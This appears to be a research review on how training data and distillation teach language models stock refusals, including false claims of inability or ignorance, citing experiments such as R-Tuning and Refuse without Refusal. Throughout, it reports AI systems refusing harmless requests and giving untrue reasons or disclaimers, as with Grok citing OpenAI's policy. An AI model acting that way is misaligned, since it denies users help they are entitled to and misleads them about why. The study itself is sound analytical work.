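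Chehbouni and colleagues then chose three small, older models with little safety training and trained two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on the favoured replies in the "helpful" part of the dataset and the other on those in the full dataset, then trained both further with direct preference optimisation. They tested the copies on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, many with alarming words, and 200 unsafe ones. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry".

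| Model | Harmless requests refused: helpful data only | Harmless requests refused: full dataset | Unsafe requests refused: helpful data only | Unsafe requests refused: full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

Adding the "harmless" part made the models refuse more, including when they shouldn't. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. When a user asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia copy trained only on helpful data gave a short answer. The copy trained on the full dataset replied, "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question. Can you please rephrase?"

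This comes close to showing that training caused a false claim of inability. Both copies started from the same network, and one could answer the question while the other replied that it didn't understand. But the second copy's reply is a single sample chosen by the researchers, and the model words its answers differently each time. They didn't try another prompt on the second copy, so it may have lost the ability to answer. The two training sets also differed in far more than the wording of their refusals.

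In another test, the researchers took 25 harmless requests about demographic groups and swapped in different groups. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the requests that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. The rest of each request stayed the same, so a difference in understanding is unlikely to explain the gap. Names of some minority groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the "harmless" part of the dataset, and the models may have learned to refuse when they saw such names.

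To test this, the researchers removed the examples that mentioned any of 50 such terms, about 4% of the training data. GPT-2's refusals of harmless XSTest requests fell from 34% to 23%, but Pythia's stayed about the same. A model that refuses because of a group's name but says it doesn't understand the question is giving a false reason. The tests counted all refusals together, so they don't show how often this happened.

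The researchers also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on BeaverTails, a 2023 safety dataset. Among replies that BeaverTails' own annotators had judged harmless, the classifier marked 19% as unhelpful. It makes a fair number of errors, but the gap suggests that failures to answer are much less common in BeaverTails than in Anthropic's older data.

### Repeated refusal sentences in newer datasets

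Stock refusals also seem rare in parts of BeaverTails and two other safety datasets. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, counted replies whose first 120 characters contained a standard phrase such as "I can't", "I won't", "I'm sorry, but" or "As an AI".

| Dataset | Safe replies with a stock opening | Unsafe replies with a stock opening |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.1% | 0.6% |
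| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

These figures probably understate how common stock refusals are in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF as a whole. For BeaverTails, Kadadekar used only requests that had both safe and unsafe replies, and for PKU-SafeRLHF only pairs with one of each. This excluded requests that drew only refusals. The count also combines "I won't" with "I'm unable", so it doesn't show how many replies claimed an inability.

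Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured overall repetition rather than particular phrases. They took about 100,000 safety replies from each of three datasets and 100,000 ordinary replies from Tulu 3, an open training collection. For each group, they calculated the share of two-word and three-word sequences that were distinct. A low share means the same phrases recur often.

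| Replies | Different two-word sequences | Different three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Tulu 3, safety part | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 15.2% | 54.1% |
| Tulu 3, ordinary replies | 20.5% | 71.6% |

All three sets of safety replies were more repetitive than the ordinary ones, and Liu and colleagues point to heavy reuse of phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". Length could explain part of the difference between safety and ordinary replies, because longer replies repeat more common phrases. The paper's introduction gives 4.8% as the average for the three safety datasets, but that is the figure for WildJailbreak alone, and the average is about 10%.

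They argue that such repetition makes models refuse harmless requests. In their experiment, a small Llama model's false refusal rate rose from 63% with no safety data to 84% when safety data made up 40% of the training set. But they varied the amount of safety data, not how repetitive it was. Repetition also doesn't make a refusal misleading, since "I won't help with that" can be honest however often it appears in a dataset.

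Whether a repeated refusal misleads depends on its wording, and some datasets include refusals that give reasons. *Refuse without Refusal* checked 256 examples from a safety dataset by Bianchi and colleagues. Most of the refusals opened with a standard phrase and then gave a reason. The check matched phrases and didn't test whether the reasons were true.

Other researchers draw refusals from a list. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) paired every harmful request in a training set with one of 20 fixed sentences, chosen at random. The sentences were meant to vary only in style, but they also differ in meaning. "I'm unable to help with this" could describe a missing ability, "I'm not permitted to handle that type of request" cites a rule, and "I must decline that request" gives no reason. Because the pairing was random, a model can't learn from this data when each sentence is accurate.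 It might tell one user that it is "unable" and another that it is "not permitted" when the reason is the same.

The reasoning and the reply can differ in a similar way in DirectRefusal, a dataset for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the dataset's 1,000 examples were adapted from BeaverTails and all contain the same thought: "I should not answer this question!" In one, a user asks for the actor Bill Murray's home address, and the reply begins "I'm not able to provide you with the home address". The reply adds that the information is private, so most users would understand the refusal. Without that explanation, the example would teach a model to claim it is unable to answer after reasoning that it should not.

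*Safety Tax* (2025) contrasts this fixed thought with SafeChain, a dataset whose reasoning is longer and varies with the question. In one SafeChain example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. According to the reasoning, sharing them wouldn't be safe or responsible "even if I had access to it, which I don't". Both reasons can be true, but a reply that mentioned only the lack of access would hide that the model would have refused anyway.

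## How stock phrases passed from one model's output into other models' training data

Chat models wrote many of the replies in public training datasets, and new models trained on those replies learn their stock phrases. The clearest case is UltraChat, a collection of about 1.5 million dialogues that ChatGPT wrote in 2023. A model trained on all of it opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

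A phrase can travel from one model to another in four steps:

1. A developer sends prompts to an existing chat model.
2. The developer saves the replies, including any disclaimers and refusals.
3. A new model trains on the saved replies and learns their wording.
4. People publish the new model's replies, as datasets or as ordinary web text, and other developers collect them.

There is evidence for every step, but it comes from different models. Most of it concerns disclaimers or refusals in general, not false reasons for refusing.

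### Where "As an AI language model" appears

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counts stock phrases in four training datasets. The Pile is a pretraining collection from before chatbot transcripts were common, and Dolma is a later one that includes some. The other two are the instruction and preference data for OLMo 2, an open model whose developer released a copy from each stage of training. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

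| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Instruction data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile's 383 billion tokens, so people evidently rarely used it before chatbots did. It appears roughly 730 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and about 1,700 times in the instruction data, which has some 4,000 times less text. The rate in the instruction data is therefore nearly 10,000 times higher. Šekrst estimated the size of the instruction and preference data from character counts, and the version of Dolma is a stand-in for OLMo 2's exact pretraining text, but small errors hardly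 matter when the difference is this large.

Šekrst had expected OLMo 2 to pick up the phrase in pretraining, because Dolma contains chatbot transcripts. To check, Šekrst gave the smallest version, with about a billion parameters, the same prompts about whether it has an inner life after each stage of training. After pretraining on four trillion tokens, the model referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its replies. After supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens, it did so in 31.1%. Preference training then added only about two percentage points.

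The pretrained model could already imitate a chatbot. Across its pretraining, 74% of the replies in which it spoke as an AI came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about one. Fine-tuning made this the model's usual way of speaking, at least in the chat format. When Šekrst removed the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of replies in which the fine-tuned model spoke as an AI fell from 31.1% to 7.1%.

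This traces the boilerplate to the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't show who wrote each reply. A person who had read many of ChatGPT's answers could have typed the same phrase. Preference data also contains rejected replies, so a high count there doesn't mean training favoured the phrase.

Of these phrases, "I don't have access" is the most relevant to false claims of inability. People used it before chatbots, as in "I don't have access to a car". In both pretraining collections, it is a quarter to a third as common as "I don't have time", but in the instruction and preference data it is seven to nine times as common. The counts don't show what the speaker lacked access to, or whether the claim was true.

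### How ChatGPT's disclaimers reached a new model

The UltraChat dataset shows the first three steps together. Ding, Chen and colleagues built it without questions from human users (*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, 2023). For the part about general knowledge, they asked ChatGPT for 30 broad topics, then for 30 to 50 subtopics of each, then for questions about every subtopic. They based further questions on a list of 10,000 well-known people, places and things. Two copies of ChatGPT then held each conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant.

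The copy that played the user tended to drift into the assistant's role if it saw only the conversation so far, so the researchers gave it prompts describing different personalities. They also cleaned the finished dialogues, but the stock phrases they mention removing are pleasantries such as "Thank you" and "You're welcome". They kept 1,468,352 dialogues and used them to train their own model, UltraLLaMA. During training they scored it only on the assistant's turns, where any disclaimers would be.

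A few months later, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the whole dataset. They found that the model put capital letters in the wrong places and began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked "How do I clean my car?"

*Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment* describes correcting capitalization errors in about 5% of the UltraChat dataset and applying several filters to focus the data on helpfulness and remove unwanted replies. About 200,000 dialogues were left, or roughly one in seven. The paper doesn't count disclaimers separately, so the size of the cut doesn't show how common they were.

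This is direct evidence that distillation passes on stock wording, because the teacher, the dataset and the student are all known, and the developers blamed the student's phrase on the data. It is weaker as an experiment, because the filtering affected much more than the disclaimers, and Tunstall and colleagues don't report how often the phrase appeared afterward.

The example also doesn't show why the phrase appeared in an answer about car cleaning. ChatGPT may have used it on ordinary questions like this one, or it may have used it mostly where it fitted, such as when the simulated user asked about the assistant's own habits, and the student then overused it. Deleting every dialogue that contains the phrase would work in both cases, but in the second it would also delete good answers to personal questions.

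Zephyr's next stage of training also used model-written text, from a dataset called UltraFeedback. It has 64,000 prompts, each with four replies from models such as Claude, Falcon and Llama. GPT-4 scored the replies for qualities including honesty and helpfulness, and Zephyr learned to prefer the highest-scoring reply to one of the others. Disclaimers could return through these replies. If GPT-4 gave replies with disclaimers higher scores for honesty, the training would reinforce the disclaimers, though Tunstall and colleagues didn't test this.

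### True, but beside the point

"I don't have personal experiences" is a fair description of a chat model that is about to list steps for cleaning a car. The model learned the steps from what people have written about cleaning cars, so they are no worse for its never having washed one. But people generally assume that a speaker mentions something because it is relevant, so a user who reads the disclaimer may decide that the steps are guesswork, or that only a car owner could give reliable ones.

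Suppose a user asks how culture influences logical reasoning, and the model begins, "I don't have personal experiences or emotions, but", then gives a normal answer. This boilerplate probably does little harm, because the model still answers the question. If the model stopped after the disclaimer, the disclaimer would still be true, but the refusal would be misleading. The user would think the question calls for personal experience, when the model could have answered it from what it has read.

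The sentence is appropriate when someone asks a chatbot about its happiest childhood memory, so a developer has to compare the sentence with the question to find the bad cases. Checking whether the sentence is true, or filtering on the reply alone, won't find them.

### Grok and the policy of another company

A model's replies can reach later models' training data through the web. This became news in December 2023, when an X user posted a screenshot of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, declining a question. The Hindu reported that Grok said it wasn't permitted to answer under "OpenAI's use case policy".

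OpenAI's policy doesn't govern xAI's chatbot, so the reason the chatbot gave for refusing was false, and a user who believed it would have looked for the rule in the wrong company's documents. The refusal is also much better evidence of copying than an ordinary "I can't help with that". Two companies might independently teach their models that wording, but xAI had no reason to write instructions that named a competitor's policy.

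Igor Babuschkin, who worked on Grok at xAI, said in a post quoted by The Daily Dot that the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in a large amount of web data. He called the problem very rare and said that future versions wouldn't have it. Many people on X suspected instead that xAI had used OpenAI's work more directly.

Šekrst's results fit part of Babuschkin's account. A small amount of chatbot text from the web was enough for OLMo 2 to produce a disclaimer occasionally, but not habitually, so a very rare slip is about what one would expect from such leakage. The comparison is loose because Grok was a far larger model and was trained on different text.

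Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that Musk admitted in court on 30 April 2026 that xAI had, to some extent, distilled OpenAI's models. His testimony makes distillation harder to dismiss as the source of the 2023 refusal, but it doesn't settle the question because the report doesn't say which versions of Grok were involved or when the distillation happened. Under either explanation, the wording started with OpenAI's models.

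### Refusals before any chat training

If chatbot text on the web affects pretraining, a pretrained network might refuse requests before its developer has taught it to. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained networks and to the chat models built from them. They counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry", and checked replies by hand. On average, the pretrained networks refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests.

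Two of the networks, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were released after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, trained on web pages from before November 2022, which can't include ChatGPT's replies. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but usually in short, blunt statements. A network can therefore learn to refuse without training on ChatGPT's output, perhaps because human assistants in ordinary text also turn down improper requests, as one reader of the post suggested. ChatGPT's output may still have shaped how the newer networks word their refusals.

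LLaMA 1 can also be roughly compared before and after distillation. Ding and colleagues describe how its chat version, Vicuna, was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The pretrained model refused bluntly, while Vicuna gave long, moralising explanations. Because Vicuna was built from the same network and the source of its new replies is known, this is fairly good evidence that distillation changed the style of refusal. However, Kissane and colleagues judged the difference by reading the replies and didn't measure it, and LLaMA 1's replies were often poor in general.

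Some claims of inability did not come from ChatGPT. When the researchers altered LLaMA 1's internal activations to make it refuse more, it often said that it didn't understand the request or wasn't capable of it. They called these "incompetent refusals". In a comment under the post, a participant reported similar replies from Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, the dataset that doesn't contain the phrase "as an AI language model". Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers as user and assistant. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, Pythia refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence.

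So distillation can't be the only source of such claims. The claims may have been true, though. Pythia often produced nonsense, and it may have been too weak to do what it was asked.

Readers of the post also questioned whether Qwen and Gemma had learned only from the web. Qwen's developer has said it used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text for Qwen2, and the readers suspected something similar for Qwen 1.5. Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could also affect refusals. Kissane and colleagues listed this uncertainty about the pretraining data as a limitation. A refusal from a "pretrained" model may therefore come from distillation that took place before fine-tuning.

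According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), LLM-jp, a Japanese project that builds open models, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to rewrite the questions and answers in a corpus of about 87 billion tokens. LLM-jp then trained on the result in "mid-training", a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The corpus already contained text from other models, so some of it had passed through at least two models. LLM-jp also added synthetic datasets NVIDIA had released, including 273.6 billion tokens of questions and answers about code.

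This is step 4 on a very large scale, though most of the text concerns code, mathematics and reasoning, where refusals should be uncommon. The developers also asked for accurate and complete answers, which should have discouraged refusals. The report is evidence that model-written text now enters training early and gets reused, but it is not evidence that refusal wording survived.

### What developers filter out

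Developers of recent open models have noticed that text from a teacher model can carry facts and attitudes that don't belong to the student model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successor, describes a filter that removes any mention of date cutoffs, to stop the model from making up facts about itself. The filter also removes examples whose prompt or reply indicates that the text is to or from a particular model. Each phase of filtering typically removed 0% to 1% of the data.

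That is a small share, but boilerplate also makes up little of the data. Even "as an AI, I", the most frequent stock phrase in OLMo 2's instruction data, occurs only about seven times per million tokens. Removing well under 1% of the examples could eliminate nearly all the boilerplate.

LLM-jp adopted OpenAI's conversation format, whose default opening message identifies the model as ChatGPT. The developers changed the message to identify the model as LLM-jp-4. They also let whoever runs the model supply its knowledge cutoff, with December 2025 as the default.

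A model may introduce itself as ChatGPT because its developer left a default in place, not because it copied ChatGPT's replies. Changing that default gives the model the right name at the start of each conversation, but does not alter the text that gpt-oss-120b wrote for its training.

In audits of the model-written data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally wrote as if they belonged to a particular party or country. It searched for patterns such as "our nation" and "our values" and deleted every example that matched. The finding concerns political language rather than refusals, but it is direct evidence that a teacher's "we" can end up in a student's training data, much as OpenAI's policy ended up in Grok's reply.

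Filters like these work best when the borrowed text contains a telltale word, such as the company name in "Under OpenAI's policy." The sentence "I don't have access to lyrics" mentions no company, date or country, so it would probably pass, although it is more misleading than the OpenAI phrase when the model can recite the song.

A developer could filter training data by searching for the wording of disclaimers, but this would delete many honest declines along with the misleading ones. It would also catch unrelated sentences, because a phrase like "I don't have" often appears in text that has nothing to do with declining. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) used such a search to prepare an evaluation. The researchers dropped questions whose replies contained phrases such as "as an AI", "I don't have" or "I am not capable of", and kept 11,515 of 15,000.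 The dropped questions typically asked about experiences, emotions or physical sensations, and the researchers considered the models right to decline them.

### When matching words don't prove copying

A matching phrase is stronger evidence of copying when two models would be unlikely to produce it independently. Li and colleagues recorded the standard bare refusals of several models. GPT-4o usually wrote "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," which made up 72% of its 144 bare refusals. The standard refusal from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the same sentence without the apology.

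Meta's model could have come to refuse in nearly the same words as OpenAI's without being trained on OpenAI's replies. There are only so many short, polite ways to refuse, and guidelines that ask for a brief apology and a statement of inability will lead different companies to nearly the same sentence. Raters with similar tastes could have the same effect. Wording also varied within Meta. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B usually wrote "I can't fulfill that request," which differed more from the larger Meta model's refusal than that refusal did from OpenAI's.

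Stronger evidence would be a record of the training data, like the one for Zephyr, or a detail that shared guidelines wouldn't produce, such as the wrong company's name or an unusual mistake. If a teacher model always misspelled a word in its refusals and a student model made the same error, shared guidelines would be a poor explanation.

### Distillation in 2025 and 2026

Semafor describes distillation as common in AI but less and less accepted. It reports that many open Chinese models were distilled from American ones, and that the US government has accused China of industrial espionage over the practice. This is a journalist's summary, not a count. Technical reports give firmer but narrower evidence. LLM-jp names the model that generated its data, and NVIDIA refers openly to its teacher models. Companies that distil a competitor's model against its wishes have good reason not to disclose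 it, so a count based on technical reports would probably be too low.

It is less clear whether newer distilled models still inherit refusal wording. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 1B, a 2025 model, whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 replies, typically starting with the old disclaimer "As an AI language model". But Li and colleagues found that newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give reasons. Neither study compared a student with its teacher. A direct test would train two students on replies from the same current model, with the stock refusals removed from one student's data, and count how often each used them.

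As teacher models explain more of their refusals, student models will also copy more reasons that may not apply to the students. Developers will find these reasons harder to filter out than a fixed template because the wording varies.

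## Training experiments that change the refusal examples

To test whether example refusals cause misleading ones, researchers have to change the examples, retrain the model and compare the results. Several groups have done this with mostly small open models. Starting the example refusals with a stock sentence makes a model refuse harmless requests more often, sometimes with a false reason. Training a model to say "I don't know" causes false claims of ignorance more directly, because the model also learns to say it about questions it could answer.

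### Taking a refusal apart

Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested which part of an example refusal causes problems when models are trained on it. They took 256 replies to harmful requests from a public safety dataset and had a Llama model rewrite each as a refusal statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", followed by a rationale explaining what was wrong with the request. They then made versions without one of the parts or with the refusal statement moved.

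The researchers mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary examples and used each mixture to train four pretrained models with identical settings. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with two sets of harmless requests that contain alarming words (XSTest and OKTest) and two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

| Safety examples | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | AdvBench, harmful | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
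|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Statement alone | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Statement in the middle of the rationale | 58% | 52% | 3% | 3% |
| Statement after the rationale | 60% | 54% | 2% | 4% |
| Rationale alone | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Rationale that never names the request | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| Rationale that names the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

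Removing one opening sentence from 256 examples raised compliance with harmless XSTest requests from 39% to 71%. The other three models improved by 24 to 28 percentage points, as did much larger models. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, went from 50% to 75%. Moving the sentence to the end of the reply had about two-thirds of the effect of removing it.

The rationale works better when it names the problematic act in the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", than when it could follow any request, as in "this kind of behaviour is illegal".

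Removing the statement reduced safety slightly. Without it, Mistral-7B complied with 6% of MaliciousInstruct requests, up from none, and with 8% when the rationale named the request. When Kim and Kim had GPT-5.1 judge the replies instead, removing the statement changed harmful compliance by at most three percentage points. On four collections of harmful requests, many disguised to get past a model's training, Llama's average compliance rate was 21% with the statement and 20% without it.

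Rationales are longer than statements, but their length doesn't explain the result. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, Llama trained on the shortened versions still complied with 74% of the XSTest requests. More data widened the gap. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, the model trained only on statements complied with 16% of the requests, and the one trained only on rationales complied with 70%.

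### Why a fixed opening has this effect

Starting every safety example the same way seems to be enough to push a model into refusing, even without words like "sorry" and "cannot". When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama's compliance on XSTest fell from 71% to 44%, nearly as low as with a real refusal statement. The model learns to produce that opening when a prompt contains a suspicious word, and then continues as the examples did, with a warning.

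The researchers also replaced single words in the requests with blanks and measured how much the model's choice of first word changed. They inspected 79 XSTest requests by hand. In 78 of them, the words that mattered most to the rationale-only model carried the meaning of the request. For the model trained on statements and rationales, this was true in only seven, and in 48 an isolated risky word mattered most.

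In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the statement only to the roughly 51 training replies whose requests contained a chosen word, such as "shoot", and left the rest as rationales. Compliance with harmless requests containing "shoot" fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 88% or above when the statement was tied to a different word. The effect was less specific to the word for "money", where compliance fell from 60% to 36% when the statement was tied to that word, but also fell to 42% in each of the other four versions.

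Varying the wording helped somewhat. With 15 different statements in place of the original ones, Llama complied with 55% of the XSTest requests, but Gemma-2-9B didn't improve. The 15 statements also differed in whether they gave a reason. "According to my safety guidelines, I must refrain from supplying details" cites a rule, while "Regrettably, I cannot assist" gives no reason. Training one model on each kind would have shown whether honest wording has any drawbacks, but Kim and Kim used all 15 together.

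The researchers' method of counting refusals may exaggerate the gap. Their judge, another Llama model, was told to count a reply as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer, even if an answer followed. One reply they classify as a failure says that an AI language model has no physical abilities and can't score a goal in football, then gives shooting tips. A model that has learned to open with an apology scores worse under this rule even when it goes on to help. The judge agreed well with human evaluators, but the researchers checked this on the rationale-only model, which had the fewest apologies to count. The "Thank you for asking!" result is harder to explain this way, because that phrase isn't a disclaimer.

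### When the template brings a reason with it

Kim and Kim measured false refusals but not whether the stated reasons were true. Some of their sample replies, however, show how a false refusal can come with an untrue reason. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on statements and rationales responded that it couldn't explain "anything that could potentially cause harm or damage", while the one trained only on rationales gave the steps.

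The reason is false, since blowing up a balloon is harmless. The words "blow up" probably triggered the refusal, rather than the stated reason, and the model repeated the talk of harm that usually came next in the training examples. The reason was true in those examples, where people were asking about things like counterfeiting.

At least one of the "statement alone" examples printed in the paper still gives a reason, since it declines to help with "inappropriate or illegal activities". A model that learns this sentence as its standard refusal will falsely accuse the user of wrongdoing whenever it refuses a harmless request.

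Asked about a cracked pipe, the model trained on statements and rationales gave an answer closer to a false claim of inability. It replied that, as an AI language model, it had no physical capabilities to fix pipes, and recommended a plumber. This is true but irrelevant, like the disclaimer about personal experiences in an answer on car cleaning. The model trained only on rationales explained how to use epoxy putty. The paper doesn't identify the source of the first model's wording, which may have come from the safety examples, the ordinary examples or the pretraining text.

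The researchers picked out these individual replies, and nobody has counted how often such reasons appear. The experiment shows that the opening statement causes excess refusals. Some of those refusals give reasons that don't fit.

### What models say when they don't know

Safety examples teach a model to decline harmful requests. The next experiments concern factual questions. The theory predicts problems with these because the person writing the examples doesn't know what the model knows.

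Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a simple account of what happens. For a question it knows something about, a network can learn to connect the question with its answer. For an unfamiliar one it has nothing to connect, so the best it can do is learn a single "blind guess" that fits all the unfamiliar examples about equally well:

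P_guess = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target reply (or the reward) for example i, and L is the training loss. P_guess does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, it is the mix of target replies in the unfamiliar examples.

To test this, researchers trained two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection. In one training set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. On new questions that were familiar, each model favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers shifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's shifted towards B and C.

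A second experiment used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and bears directly on false ignorance. Kang and colleagues asked the pretrained network each question 12 times to see how familiar it was, then trained three models:

| Labels in the training data | Reply to familiar questions | Reply to unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | Mostly correct | Increasingly wrong answers |
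| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions only | Mostly correct | Increasingly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | A mixture of answers and "I don't know" | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar ones |

The last row is the best experimental evidence that training can cause false claims of ignorance. The last two models were trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels and differed only in which questions had them. With random labels, the model said "I don't know" as readily to questions the pretrained network could answer as to those it couldn't. The theory predicts this result when the writer's gaps in knowledge have no pattern the model could learn.

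One of Goldberg's readers objected that training a model on a fact it doesn't know may simply teach it that fact. The result in the first row is a partial answer, because even if the model learned the facts in its examples, it also learned to guess on new questions.

Rewards had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed, because a guess could not score lower. When "I don't know" scored zero, the model declined more often as questions became less familiar. Like other penalties for wrong answers, this second scheme can also teach false ignorance, because declining scores higher on average than answering whenever the model has less than a 60% chance of being right.

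A reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers also depend on how such answers were labeled in its training data. Kang and colleagues found that when every unfamiliar answer in the training data was marked correct, the reward model scored new unfamiliar answers as correct, whether or not they were, and that when every one was marked wrong, it scored new ones as wrong. They tested only factual answers. But if the same holds for claims about a model's abilities, a reward model whose raters had approved most of the claims they couldn't check would give high scores to new claims of that kind.

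All this applies most clearly to questions whose answers a model either knows or doesn't. Kang and colleagues point out that many real questions fall in between, and that they trained their models for specific tasks, not as general assistants.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Relabelling the unfamiliar questions worked well in that experiment, and other researchers have turned the idea into training methods. The best known is *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). A developer asks the pretrained model each training question once, then labels the question certain if the reply matches the correct answer and uncertain if it doesn't.

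The main version keeps the correct answer in every training example and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it, so the user still gets an answer, with a warning if needed. Another version produces real refusals by replacing the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 stock sentences.

Several of those sentences are about what is known or available to anyone, rather than what the model knows, such as "It is not known", "It is impossible to know" and "There is no public information available". After training, a model that was asked where the tennis player Blaine Willenborg was born replied, "It is not known", although he was born in Miami. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, it said that this was impossible to know, although he died in Paris.

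The model was probably right to decline, since a copy trained in the ordinary way guessed New York and Lyon. But it gave a false reason. The refusal presented a gap in the model's knowledge as a question nobody can answer, which gives the user no reason to look the answer up. The wording comes from the training examples. Zhang and colleagues had borrowed the 16 sentences from earlier work and attached them to questions that had known answers. Another of those sentences, "I'm not sure", would have been honest.

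R-Tuning also makes models decline questions they could answer. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many, but their other figures allow an estimate. On ParaRel, a set of short questions about facts such as a person's citizenship, the pretrained LLaMA-7B answered 37.8% correctly. After R-Tuning, the model answered 44.1% of the questions and declined the rest. The pretrained model had been right on 72.2% of the questions the tuned model answered, which is 31.9% of the full set. The remaining 5.9 percentage points are questions that the pretrained model got right and the tuned model declined, or about 16% of the pretrained model's correct answers. The same calculation gives the following shares for all three models.

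| Network | Known questions declined, subjects seen in training | Known questions declined, new subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 12% | 37% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16% | 49% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17% | 40% |

On new subjects, LLaMA-7B declined about half of the questions it had been able to answer. Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks, but the habit of refusing carries over better than the ability to tell when to refuse.

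Refusals learned in training also don't always carry over to new prompts. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained with an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in half of its prompts. Without that instruction in the test prompts, the model stopped declining altogether, and its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The same kind of training can therefore produce too many claims of ignorance or none, depending on what the examples have in common.

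### Labels that go out of date during training

One cause of these errors is that the developer tests the network before training, and training then changes what it can recall. Suppose a network fails a question about the capital of Burkina Faso, perhaps because it isn't used to the format. The developer writes "I don't know" as the target reply, which is true or nearly true at the time. A few hundred examples later, the network has got better at recalling what it learned in pretraining and could answer "Ouagadougou", but training on that label still teaches it to say, now falsely, that it doesn't know.

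The R-Tuning results suggest that refusal training can make a model decline questions it could have learned to answer correctly. The pretrained LLaMA-7B got 37.8% of the ParaRel questions right, while a copy that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers got 63.7% right on new questions about the same subjects. The refusal-trained copy answered only 44.1% of the new questions, so at least 19.6% of them must have been questions that it declined and the other copy answered correctly. Some of the other copy's improvement over the pretrained model may have come from learning which answers are common rather than from better recall.

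Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, named this problem "dynamic conflict" and measured it. They briefly trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered almost perfectly, so the training taught it hardly any new facts. The probability it gave the correct letter still rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 0.5. On TriviaQA, where they counted correct answers over ten attempts, the figure was 12%.

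The 69% includes any rise, even one from 0.20 to 0.21, so it doesn't mean that the model had learned to answer 69% of the questions it used to miss. Ordinary fine-tuning on MMLU raised its overall accuracy by less than three points. The TriviaQA figure is probably a better guide to open questions, where the model has no list of options to choose from.

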